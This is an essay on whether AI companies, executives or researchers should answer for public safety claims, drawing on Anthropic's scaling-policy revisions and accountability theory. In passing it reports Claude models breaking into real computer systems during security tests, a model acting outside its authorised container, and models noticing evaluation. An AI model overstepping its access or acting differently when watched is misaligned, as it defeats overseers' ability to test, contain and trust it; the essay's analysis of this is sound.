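# Who should answer for AI safety claims: companies, executives or researchers

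## What counts as a safety claim, and what it is to answer for one

A safety claim is a public statement by a company that builds advanced artificial intelligence (AI), or by one of its executives or researchers, about how dangerous its systems are, how well it has safeguarded them, or what it will do if the danger grows. Executives and researchers often make these claims in their own names. Legislators, investors and customers rely on them because outsiders can seldom inspect the systems. When a claim proves false, misleading or short-lived, people disagree about whether the company, its executives or the staff who do the work should answer for it. Some think nobody in particular should, because the fault lies in the conditions under which they all work.

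An exchange between two researchers raised this question in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, and announced it on the social platform X. He had spent three years at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He said both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

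Coxon criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes and race anyway because they believe no rival would be as careful. Coxon, who left before any of his Anthropic equity vested, said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would.

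Within a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its makers intend.) "Jacob is correct here," Hubinger wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026): "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was doing its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that it was not clear one was on the way.

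It is unclear whose claim Hubinger was making, because he switched between "we", "I" and "Anthropic" within three sentences. "We" believe that AI could kill everyone, "I" put the chance above 10%, "Anthropic" is trying its best, and "we" have no plan, where the last "we" might mean the company or the whole field. The Next Web and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, took the last "we" to mean Anthropic, though The Next Web also stressed that the 10% was a personal estimate and not a company forecast. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, prefaced his own supporting posts by saying that he wrote in a personal capacity. The writer Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, attributed the whole affair to the company.

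Neither Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, nor The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported an immediate reply from Anthropic. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson later said that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open that AI would bring both benefits and unprecedented risks. In the remarks City AM printed, the spokesperson neither endorsed nor rejected Hubinger's figure, and did not mention the missing plan.

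### Kinds of claim, and how each goes wrong

It helps to sort statements like Hubinger's by what would make them faulty.

"We do not yet have a plan" is a report of fact that is true or false today, and Anthropic is well placed to say which. Marks's remark, also in Axios, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" is also a report of fact, and a staff survey could test it. A report can mislead even when every part of it is true. With safety claims, this is a more common worry than outright falsehood, because the facts usually come with an interpretation. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The advocate Nathan Calvin later complained that the company had told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals",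 and had then backed away from that account. The dispute was over whether the misconfiguration, which nobody denied, explained the models' behaviour. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed two alignment issues alongside a failure of operational security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin in October. According to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei agreed that the letter could have been handled better and took responsibility for it.

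Hubinger's 10% is a forecast, so the fault to look for is bad calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time. Nobody can judge calibration from a single forecast of extinction. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and humanity survives. The first had given survival a 90% chance and the second 99%, so the evidence favours the second by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. A reader who began evenly split between them should end at about 52 to 48 in favour of the second. Survival would therefore be only weak evidence against Hubinger's forecast, and after extinction nobody would be left to assess it.

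A critic can examine the forecaster's reasons and his record on nearer-term questions. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) recalled, for instance, Amodei's warning in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. That forecast has a date, but the phrase "could be capable of" leaves room for argument when the date comes. Hubinger's own figure was not eccentric. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave 5% to extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified loss of control. The Next Web noted that plenty of serious researchers give far lower figures.

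A commitment is a promise about future conduct, and it is faulty if the speaker breaks it or never meant to keep it. Hubinger made none. The best-known example at Anthropic is its Responsible Scaling Policy. By Calvin's account, the policy's third version abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. "Broken" may not be the right word for this, because a company that rewrites a promise before the conditions for keeping it arise has not breached it, as it would if it met those conditions and carried on regardless. But people who trusted the company because of the promise have still lost something, and classifying promises only as kept or broken leaves out that loss.

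The remaining claims are opinions, such as Hubinger's belief that Anthropic is trying its best, or Coxon's that neither company is acting responsibly, and no measurement can settle them. The clearest fault an opinion can have is insincerity, and the companies are accused of both understating and exaggerating the danger. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. Axios reported that critics suspect Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them. Both accusations could be true of different people, but they are unlikely to be true of the same person at the same time.

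Making a safety claim is different from deciding to train or release a model. The characteristic fault in such a decision is recklessness, which means knowingly running a risk that one cannot justify. "Gambling with our lives" is a charge of recklessness. A company could describe the danger honestly and still be reckless to go on, or it could take every sensible precaution and still lie about the test results. In the same reply to Calvin, Amodei defends going on by appealing to what he calls the "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier can show that responsible development is possible and so raise the standard for the rest. Hubinger could be right about every fact he reported without settling whether that defence justifies the risk. His candour does bear on the decision in one way, because someone who has said 10% in public cannot plead later that he had no idea of the risk.

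### Where the claims appear

All these kinds of safety claim appear in documents that differ in who writes them and who can check them. A company usually publishes a system card with a new model, reporting the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. Most of these claims are, or should be, factual. A safety framework is the company's policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model fails, so it consists mostly of commitments. A risk report assesses the overall danger from the company's models and relies more on judgement. Many statements combine these kinds of claim. In its post of 31 August, for example, Anthropic reported what its models had done, gave its opinion of the causes, and said it was planning an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

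Safety claims also appear in less formal places. Executives write essays. Amodei published one of nearly 4,000 words calling on the industry to pace the frontier, and ten days later Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Staff post on X or sign letters. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed one asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" development. Companies also testify before legislators and answer their written questions.

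The securities filing is the newest place where companies make safety claims. Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic had to publish a prospectus, filed on Form S-1, that tells investors the risks. By Ortutay's count, risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in the version made public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in this version that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people "within our organization" share the concern. In the draft that Reuters saw a month earlier, Anthropic also wrote that models may notice that someone is evaluating them, and that this places "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This limitation matters for every other document on the list. A system card, for example, can describe the tests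 accurately and still be a poor guide to the model.

### What answering involves

In everyday use, "accountability" can mean almost any good behaviour. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wanted a narrower definition that would let people tell whether an official or agency was subject to accountability at all. He was writing about the European Union's institutions, but his definition applies fairly easily to companies.

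For Bovens, accountability is a relation between an actor, who may be a person or an organisation, and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a single journalist. The actor must be under some obligation to the forum. That obligation may be formal, like a duty to appear before a court; informal, like the pressure to hold a press conference; or voluntary, like an audit the actor chooses to undergo.

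The account has three stages. First, the actor informs the forum about its conduct and, where something has gone wrong, explains and justifies what it did. The forum then questions the actor, and may challenge whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences, which range from fines and dismissal to the unpleasantness of explaining oneself in front of television cameras. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, so a forum that could punish the actor but decides not to has still held it to account. The forum also doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave parliament to apply the pressure.

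Bovens insists that transparency is not enough for accountability. Publishing information helps a forum, but it does not alone make anyone in particular responsible for asking questions. He also excludes announcements to the public at large, because the person making them need not answer to anybody.

The September exchange completes only some of these steps. It is unclear whether the actor is Hubinger, answering for his own estimate, or Anthropic, answering for the missing plan. The forum is also unclear. Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views, and a crowd of that size cannot agree on a question or insist on an answer. Bovens (2005) allowed that a forum could be "a more virtual entity", such as the general public or one's own conscience. But in 2007 he doubted whether such diffuse audiences yet provide full accountability, since they often lack any means of judging and sanctioning.

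Hubinger gave information and some explanation, adding that the risk from current models remained low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that help to build their successors. Nothing suggests that he owed this to anyone outside the company. Reporters questioned Anthropic, but it could choose when to reply and what to leave out. Many people passed judgement. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and the British politician Darren Jones called for a multinational treaty. But they were judging the danger or what governments should do, not whether Hubinger's statement was accurate or whether Anthropic stood behind it. Anthropic could have faced consequences, such as losing reputation or customers, but these were vague. By Bovens's standard, there was little accountability, even though Hubinger disclosed a good deal.

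A quieter correspondence from the same weeks came closer to holding someone to account. On 10 August 2026 the US congressman Greg Casar wrote to Amodei to ask about the security incidents, and Amodei replied on 24 August. On 2 September Casar wrote back that the response "was insufficient". He said it did not include the logs he had asked for or fully answer a majority of his questions, including how many times in the past year a model deployed inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised container. Here an identifiable forum asked an identifiable actor about specified conduct, received an account and judged it. But a single member of Congress cannot compel an answer by letter, though he can make a refusal public and try to interest colleagues who have the power to issue a subpoena.

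The prospectus is the opposite case. The law obliges the company to make it, officers and directors sign it, and investors can sue over it. Readers disagree about how much that obligation led the company to disclose. Nolan thought the disclosures were perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly and "in the passive voice", and judged that Anthropic was playing the danger down. If he is right, the bluntest statement of that autumn was the hardest to hold anyone accountable for, while the prospectus, which had the strongest forum for accountability, was more guarded. That would not be surprising, because people choose their words more carefully when they can be held to them, and that care can make a statement either more accurate or more vague.

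In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens also distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality for which one praises an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which a forum can call the organisation to account. The distinction helps in reading what companies write about themselves. When Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company had "always been transparent", the spokesperson was claiming something like the virtue. That claim may well be deserved, but it does not identify which forum could have called the company to account had it been less forthcoming.

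### Responsibility, blame and liability

Accountability in this sense can exist without several things that people often confuse with it, including personal fault. A government minister who answers in parliament for a mistake by a civil servant she has never met is accountable for the mistake, even though she did nothing wrong.

A person is morally responsible for something if they can fairly be praised or blamed for it, whether or not anyone can demand an answer from them. If a researcher notices that a test result in a system card is wrong and keeps quiet, he is morally responsible for his silence even if nobody ever finds out.

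Blame is how other people respond to a failure, or think they should respond. It can fall on the wrong person. If readers blamed that researcher's manager for the silence, they would be blaming someone who was not responsible for it, because the manager had no way of knowing about the error.

Liability is exposure to legal penalties or damages, and it does not always match blame. In many legal systems, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. A person who breaks a public promise may deserve criticism without being legally liable.

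"Who should answer?" can mean who should give the explanation, who deserves the criticism, or who should pay, and the answer may differ for each. The question is harder in a large organisation because many people each contribute a little to an outcome, which makes it difficult to find anyone responsible for it. Bovens and others call this the problem of many hands. People join after a policy is in place and leave before it fails, so an organisation's conduct results from what Bovens calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

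Bovens describes four ways a forum can deal with this. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, which spares it from finding out who did what. It can go to the person at the top, who answers for everyone below. It can hold any member answerable for the whole, which Bovens thinks is rarely fair because it ignores the difference between the director who gave the order and the clerk who processed the data. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which he considers the most morally adequate option, though the forum must first work out what each person contributed.

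The dispute over AI safety claims follows similar lines. Some hold that the company should answer, since it issues the claims, profits from the trust they earn, and will still be there when the people who drafted them have left. Others would put the executives first, because they decide what the company promises and whether it keeps its word, and a penalty on the company alone may never reach them. A third group looks to the researchers and other staff, who know the systems best, lend the claims their credibility, and may be complicit if they knowingly help with a wrong. A fourth position does not fit on Bovens's list because it doubts the value of looking for a culprit. Its supporters say that competition between companies, together with weak rules, would produce much the same claims and broken promises whoever held the jobs, so changing those conditions would do more good than assigning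 blame.

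## The case for holding the company responsible

Companies publish system cards and safety frameworks under their own names, and readers can seldom tell who wrote which sentence, so it is practical to begin with the company. Some philosophers go further and argue that a company can be morally responsible in its own right, so that blaming it is not just a way of blaming people inside it.

### How a company can act and intend

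The American philosopher Peter French made the best-known argument of this kind in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979). He took his test of agency from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Under this test, a person is the agent of an event if what they did can be truly described as something they did intentionally. A woman who turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar is the agent of both events, because she flipped the switch on purpose. French asked whether anything a company does could pass this test.

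French thought a company could act intentionally because it has what he called an internal decision structure. This consists of an organisational chart, showing who holds which position and reports to whom, and rules, often found in company policy, for recognising when a decision counts as the company's own. When people in the right positions follow these rules, their actions can also be correctly described as the company's. French imagined three Gulf Oil executives voting on whether to join a uranium cartel. When they raise their hands in favour, Gulf Oil joins the cartel. Each executive may have private motives, but the company's reasons come from its policies and established goals, so French concluded that Gulf Oil acted intentionally.

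Anthropic makes decisions about risk in a similar way. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft each risk report and separate internal reviewers criticise it. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the dangers that other companies' systems already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Anthropic set up the trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to elect some of its directors. A statement that a model is safe becomes Anthropic's own assertion when it passes through all these steps, whereas an engineer who says the same thing to a friend is giving an opinion.

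French's argument may prove too little, because it shows that people can truly describe a company's acts as intentional, but not that a company can understand a criticism or respond to one. Christian List and Philip Pettit addressed this in *Group Agency* (2011). They count something as an agent if it forms a picture of how things are, has goals, and uses that picture to pursue them. A well-run company meets this definition, unlike a crowd leaving a stadium. They consider an agent fit to answer for a choice if the choice is morally significant, the agent can get and understand the evidence it needs to judge the options, and it controls which option it takes. A company deciding whether to release a dangerous model seems to meet these conditions, since its staff can test the model and debate what the results mean, and the company can hold the model back.

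### A release that most of the board opposed

List and Pettit also argued that a group's judgements can differ from those of its members. Their main example, the discursive dilemma, is easy to adapt to a safety claim. Suppose the three members of a company's release board agree that the company should release a model only if the tests and the safeguards are both adequate. Their judgements are as follows.

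| | Are the tests adequate? | Are the safeguards adequate? | Release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

If the board votes directly on release, it refuses. If it votes separately on the tests and the safeguards and then draws the conclusion, it releases the model. A careful company might well choose the second procedure, because it produces reasons the company can publish. The company can then announce that the model is "safe to release" when two of its three board members don't believe it, even though nobody has lied or reasoned badly. Voting on all three questions doesn't help, because the board would then accept both conditions for release but reject release, which follows from them.

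In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. When questions are logically connected in this way, no procedure can accept every consistent set of individual opinions, give each member equal weight, apply the same rule to every question, and always produce complete and consistent answers. A board that wants consistent answers has to give up at least one of the other conditions. It might let one member decide everything, or let its answers to some questions settle the others, as the release board does when it votes on the tests and safeguards separately.

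This kind of split may not be very rare. If each member were equally likely to hold each of the four possible pairs of opinions, independently of the others, 6 of the 64 possible three-member boards would split this way, or about 9%. As boards get larger, the figure approaches 25%. Members of a real board see the same evidence and talk to one another, so the true rate is probably lower. A similar gap can also arise without a vote. If one team certifies the tests and another certifies the safeguards, a manager might combine the two certificates to approve a release that neither team would have approved as a whole.

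Suppose the safeguards fail and the claim proves false. Member 1 believed the claim and was wrong, perhaps reasonably. Member 2 thought the safeguards were inadequate but lost the vote. Member 3 misjudged the safeguards but opposed the release. It would be unfair to accuse any of them of pushing through a release they thought unsafe. But the company published a claim most of its board did not believe, without telling readers that. This is a serious criticism, and it applies more naturally to the company than to any member.

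The members are still partly to blame. Somebody chose the voting procedure, and all three could see its result before publication. Any of them could have asked the company to disclose the split, and those who kept quiet share the fault for hiding it. The example supports only the conclusion that some fault can remain after each member has answered for their own part. Most false safety claims probably have simpler causes. If an executive knows that a model failed a test and orders staff to write that it passed, that order explains the false claim without a theory of group agents.

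### Many hands and one set of records

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. Like Bovens, he preferred to judge each person by their own contribution, and he accepted ignorance and compulsion as possible excuses. But this method requires evidence of who knew and did what, which outsiders rarely have about AI companies, so a forum that insisted on finding the right individual before asking questions might never ask any. When Casar wanted to know how often a model had acted outside its container, he had to ask Anthropic, because Anthropic keeps the logs. Anthropic is also the only one that can correct its system cards or withdraw its models. It can pay damages that would bankrupt most of its employees, and it will still be there after they leave.

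List and Pettit also argue that if only individuals could be held responsible, people could organise their work so that each contributed too little, or knew too little, to be blamed. The harm would be just as great, but nobody would answer for it. Holding the organisation responsible reduces the incentive to organise work this way.

### What Anthropic promised, and what it withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of these arguments because the company made a promise in 2023 and withdrew it in 2026, after its staff had changed. Anthropic (2023) announced the first version as a "public commitment" to a framework that would "evolve over time". The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

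In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the measures it described. It highlighted its commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included this commitment. The company called that version a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks acceptable.

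Anthropic's safety policy has always let the company loosen its own restrictions in some circumstances, and later versions made this easier. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, compares the wording. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. From the second version on, it could do so if a rival was about to cross one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that it would then press the US government to act.

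Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Much of what Anthropic had promised to do alone became a recommendation to the whole industry. This included security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. It also promised a roadmap of safety goals, which it said were not "hard commitments".

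Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, depending on what its rivals do. These promises apply to models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all competitors with such models can make this argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. But it makes no promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, a situation it considers likely enough to prepare for.

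### Reasons and replies

Anthropic (2026) explained that the old policy had relied on evidence and political support that never came. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was inconclusive. Governments had moved slowly. One company might also be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards, and the research organisation RAND had written that its highest security standard was "currently not possible". Anthropic argued in the policy itself that if careful companies paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

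Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writing for himself. He recalled "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed the next danger thresholds, because crossing one could have forced Anthropic to pause. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements. But his account is a problem for anyone who wants both binding promises and candid reports, since a promise that is hard to keep gives the company a motive to shade the report that would trigger it.

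Independent reviewers could ease this conflict. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a report covers an extremely capable model and the company has removed important information from the public version. Williams and Freund complain that in all other cases Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.2 in April gave the Trust power to request reviews and approve the company's choice of reviewers. This is an improvement, though outsiders still cannot demand a review.

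Few critics thought Anthropic should pause just because it had once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. But Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Habryka also believed people who break promises should answer for it. Mowshowitz agreed and complained that people had relied on the promises.

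Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, said that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that the aim had been to make regulation more likely by showing that such rules could work. He agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He conceded that the original text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more "ironclad" than they turned out to be, which he thought reflected poor judgement. But he maintained that Anthropic abides by the policies it publishes.

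Karnofsky, too, accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was binding itself irrevocably to its policy, but he added that the company had always been able to revise it. He also worried that treating every revision as dishonourable makes people afraid to admit mistakes. Mowshowitz answered that people's anger at broken commitments was what had enforced them. Both seem right to me about the incentives. Companies will promise less if critics punish every revision, but their promises will mean little if critics punish none.

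Judged individually, the people involved in this episode may not have broken any promise. Karnofsky took "significant responsibility" for the change, but he joined Anthropic full-time only in January 2025 and, as Mowshowitz notes, was not there when it made the commitments. The people who wrote the 2023 text may have meant what they wrote. Habryka, however, thought that the senior employees who drafted the policy were almost certainly involved in changing it. In either case, Anthropic both made the promise and withdrew it, through procedures that French would recognise as the company's own.

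French's account works less well for informal assurances. Habryka said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. No procedure turned those conversations into statements by Anthropic, so on French's test the company never gave the assurances, even if it gained goodwill from them. Holding the company to them requires a further principle, for example that a company must answer for an impression it knows about, benefits from and fails to correct.

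### Who could have released Anthropic from its promise

Normally, only the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. All of them are on the side of the company that made the promise. The Trust comes closest to being independent, but the board does not need its approval.

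Anthropic could answer that it needed no release from its promise, because it had promised only to follow a policy that it openly reserved the right to change. This is a good answer on the text alone, but if a company's own board can revise a promise, outsiders learn little more from it than what the company currently intends. Mowshowitz therefore wants Anthropic to write "intending" where it now writes "committed". Karnofsky objects that the policy is not so easy to revise, since he began pushing for version 3.0 a year before it appeared. Smaller changes have come faster. Anthropic (2026) lists four further versions between April and July, and the company described much of the change in the early ones as clarification.

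If the 2023 commitment was a promise to the public, probably nobody could release Anthropic from it. An employee who joined because of the promise could waive their own claim, but not anyone else's. A legislature could perhaps act for the public by replacing the promise with a legal duty to pause under stated conditions. According to Karnofsky, no such law had come close to passing.

Someone whom nobody can release from a promise may still have a good enough reason to break it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), distinguished the duty to do what we have assured others we will do from a weaker duty to protect them from losses if they rely on that assurance. A timely warning can satisfy the weaker duty. Anthropic announced the change before it reached the higher safety levels, and Mowshowitz thanked the company for the advance notice. The warning was useful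 to people who could still change their plans, but it came too late for anyone who had taken a job at Anthropic, or stopped campaigning for regulation, because of what the company promised in 2023.

Anthropic can still pause without having promised to, and in version 3.1 it said explicitly that it remained free to. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that at the end of November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The pause is some evidence that the company will make sacrifices for safety. It does not make the company more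 accountable, because no outsider could have required the pause or can now decide how long it should last.

### Whether only people can be responsible

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez rejected French's approach in "Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do" (1983). He argued that an agent is morally responsible for an act only if the agent formed the intention and carried it out with a body under its direct control. A company has no body of its own. People make its decisions and carry them out, so the responsibility is theirs. Velasquez considered talk of a company's intentions metaphorical, and feared that holding companies responsible would let guilty people escape blame.

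List and Pettit reply that a company can control what happens even when an individual employee carries it out. When boiling water cracks a sealed flask, a particular molecule may have struck the weak spot, but the boiling explains the break because another molecule would have hit if that one had missed. Similarly, an employee uploads a new model, but if she refused, the company would normally give the job to someone else. She controls whether she uploads it herself, while the company controls whether it is uploaded at all. If this is right, both can be responsible, and blaming the company does not excuse her.

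The release board poses a different problem for Velasquez, because the company judged the model safe and most of its members did not. He could reply that this judgement does not have to belong to some further mind, because three people followed a rule and it produced a result, much as a calculator would. Garrett (1989) rejected as indefensible the claim that a corporation can bear responsibility that nobody could redistribute to its members even in principle. Salviato, in a doctoral thesis, argues that companies lack the autonomy that blameworthiness requires, and instead holds individuals responsible both for direct involvement in wrongdoing and for the corporate structure behind it.

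Applied to the release board, Salviato's approach would lead a critic to ask who adopted the voting procedure and whether they should have foreseen the problem. A critic can often answer this in a young company whose founders still run it, which weakens the claim that only the company can be at fault. However, tracing a procedure to its designers becomes harder as a company ages.

Velasquez's objection matters less for accountability than for moral responsibility. A congressional committee can require a company to explain itself without deciding whether it has a mind. Axeman, in a thesis on French's view, asks whether people who morally judge corporations really want them to accept causal responsibility or pay compensation. Velasquez could accept both aims. Even if he is right, Anthropic should still produce its records and correct its mistakes, though resenting the company would make no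 sense.

### Whether a penalty reaches anyone who deserves it

The legal scholar John Coffee raised a more practical objection in his 1981 article "No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick". The title comes from a remark attributed to Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, who doubted that anyone could expect a corporation to have a conscience. A court cannot imprison a company, so it usually fines it, and Coffee thought fines often fail.

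To deter a company that weighs only expected gains and losses, a fine must be at least the gain divided by the chance of detection. If an exaggerated safety claim would bring in $100 million and the chance of detection is one in ten, the fine must be at least $1 billion. Coffee pointed out that the necessary fine can exceed everything a company owns, and increasing the fine beyond that point adds no deterrence. The biggest AI companies could pay $1 billion, but the law may not allow a court to impose that much. California's frontier AI law sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, which at the same odds would deter only exaggerated claims that bring in less than $100,000.

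Large fines also hurt the wrong people. Shareholders lose money although few of them knew about the false claim, and employees may lose their jobs. The manager who approved the claim may already have collected a bonus and left.

Shareholders profit when a misleading claim raises sales, so it is not obviously unfair for them to bear some of the loss. The risk of losing money also gives them a reason to demand better controls. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, so a fall in the share price also costs some of the people who make the claims. Coffee himself proposed an equity fine, in which the company issues new shares to a fund for victims. If a company with 900 million shares issued another 100 million, the existing owners' stake would fall from 100% to 90%. The company would keep its cash for wages and safety work, and managers who held shares would lose money along with the other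 shareholders.

Penalties do not have to involve money. French later suggested that courts should order companies to publicise their own offences, which he called the Hester Prynne sanction after the heroine of *The Scarlet Letter*. For a false safety claim, a court could order a correction as prominent as the original claim and require outside approval of the company's next few system cards. These measures would affect the company's reputation and procedures, which no employee could repair alone. They would do less to deter a manager who expects to leave before anyone discovers the falsehood, unless the company or a court can recover what she gained from it.

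## The case for holding executives responsible

A fine on a company may not affect the manager who approved a false claim, so some critics would rather question the people in charge. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei is one of the two officials who decide whether a risk report is adequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, the greatest responsibility to explain those choices falls on the people who make the most important ones.

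Executives also tend to know more than outsiders. Samuel Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority is consistent with this, but the people who joined early and now hold senior positions may also have been unusually worried to begin with. A chief executive may know less about a particular test than the engineer who ran it, but she is one of the few people who see the test results, the launch schedule and the accounts together.

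Executives make many of the best-known safety claims in their own names. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Such statements have more influence as the companies grow. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, wrote that Amodei still spoke as openly as he had when Anthropic was a small research group, although the company had become so powerful that his every word mattered.

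Executives also stand to gain more than almost anyone else. An executive with a large stake in the company has a motive to slant safety claims, and it seems fair to ask people who profit from a risk to justify it. Profit alone does not make someone responsible, though, since small shareholders who have never heard of the model also profit.

### When an office-holder is responsible

Dennis Thompson, who named the problem of many hands, argued in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that a person is responsible for an outcome to the extent that their act or omission was a cause of it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. He did not think leaders should answer for everything that happens below them. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, he argued that putting all the responsibility on the person at the top distorts the idea of responsibility, as does spreading it over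 the whole group.

Suppose a chief executive approves a new model for release. The system card states that the model's safeguards block requests for help with biological weapons. A month later, outsiders find an easy way around the safeguards, and reporters learn that an internal team had found it before the launch.

The executive's approval was a cause, because the company would not have released the model without it. She might reply that the board would have replaced her with someone willing to sign. Thompson rejects this excuse because her replacement could use it too, as could everyone after that, and nobody would be responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, ignoring anyone who would have stepped in. This doesn't make her the only cause or the main one. But if she neglected a duty of her office, a forum may fairly single her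 out, even if the engineers contributed more to the failure. It helps to describe the outcome narrowly, since it is easier to hold one person responsible for approving a system card that left out a known weakness than for "the dangers of AI", which nobody in particular caused.

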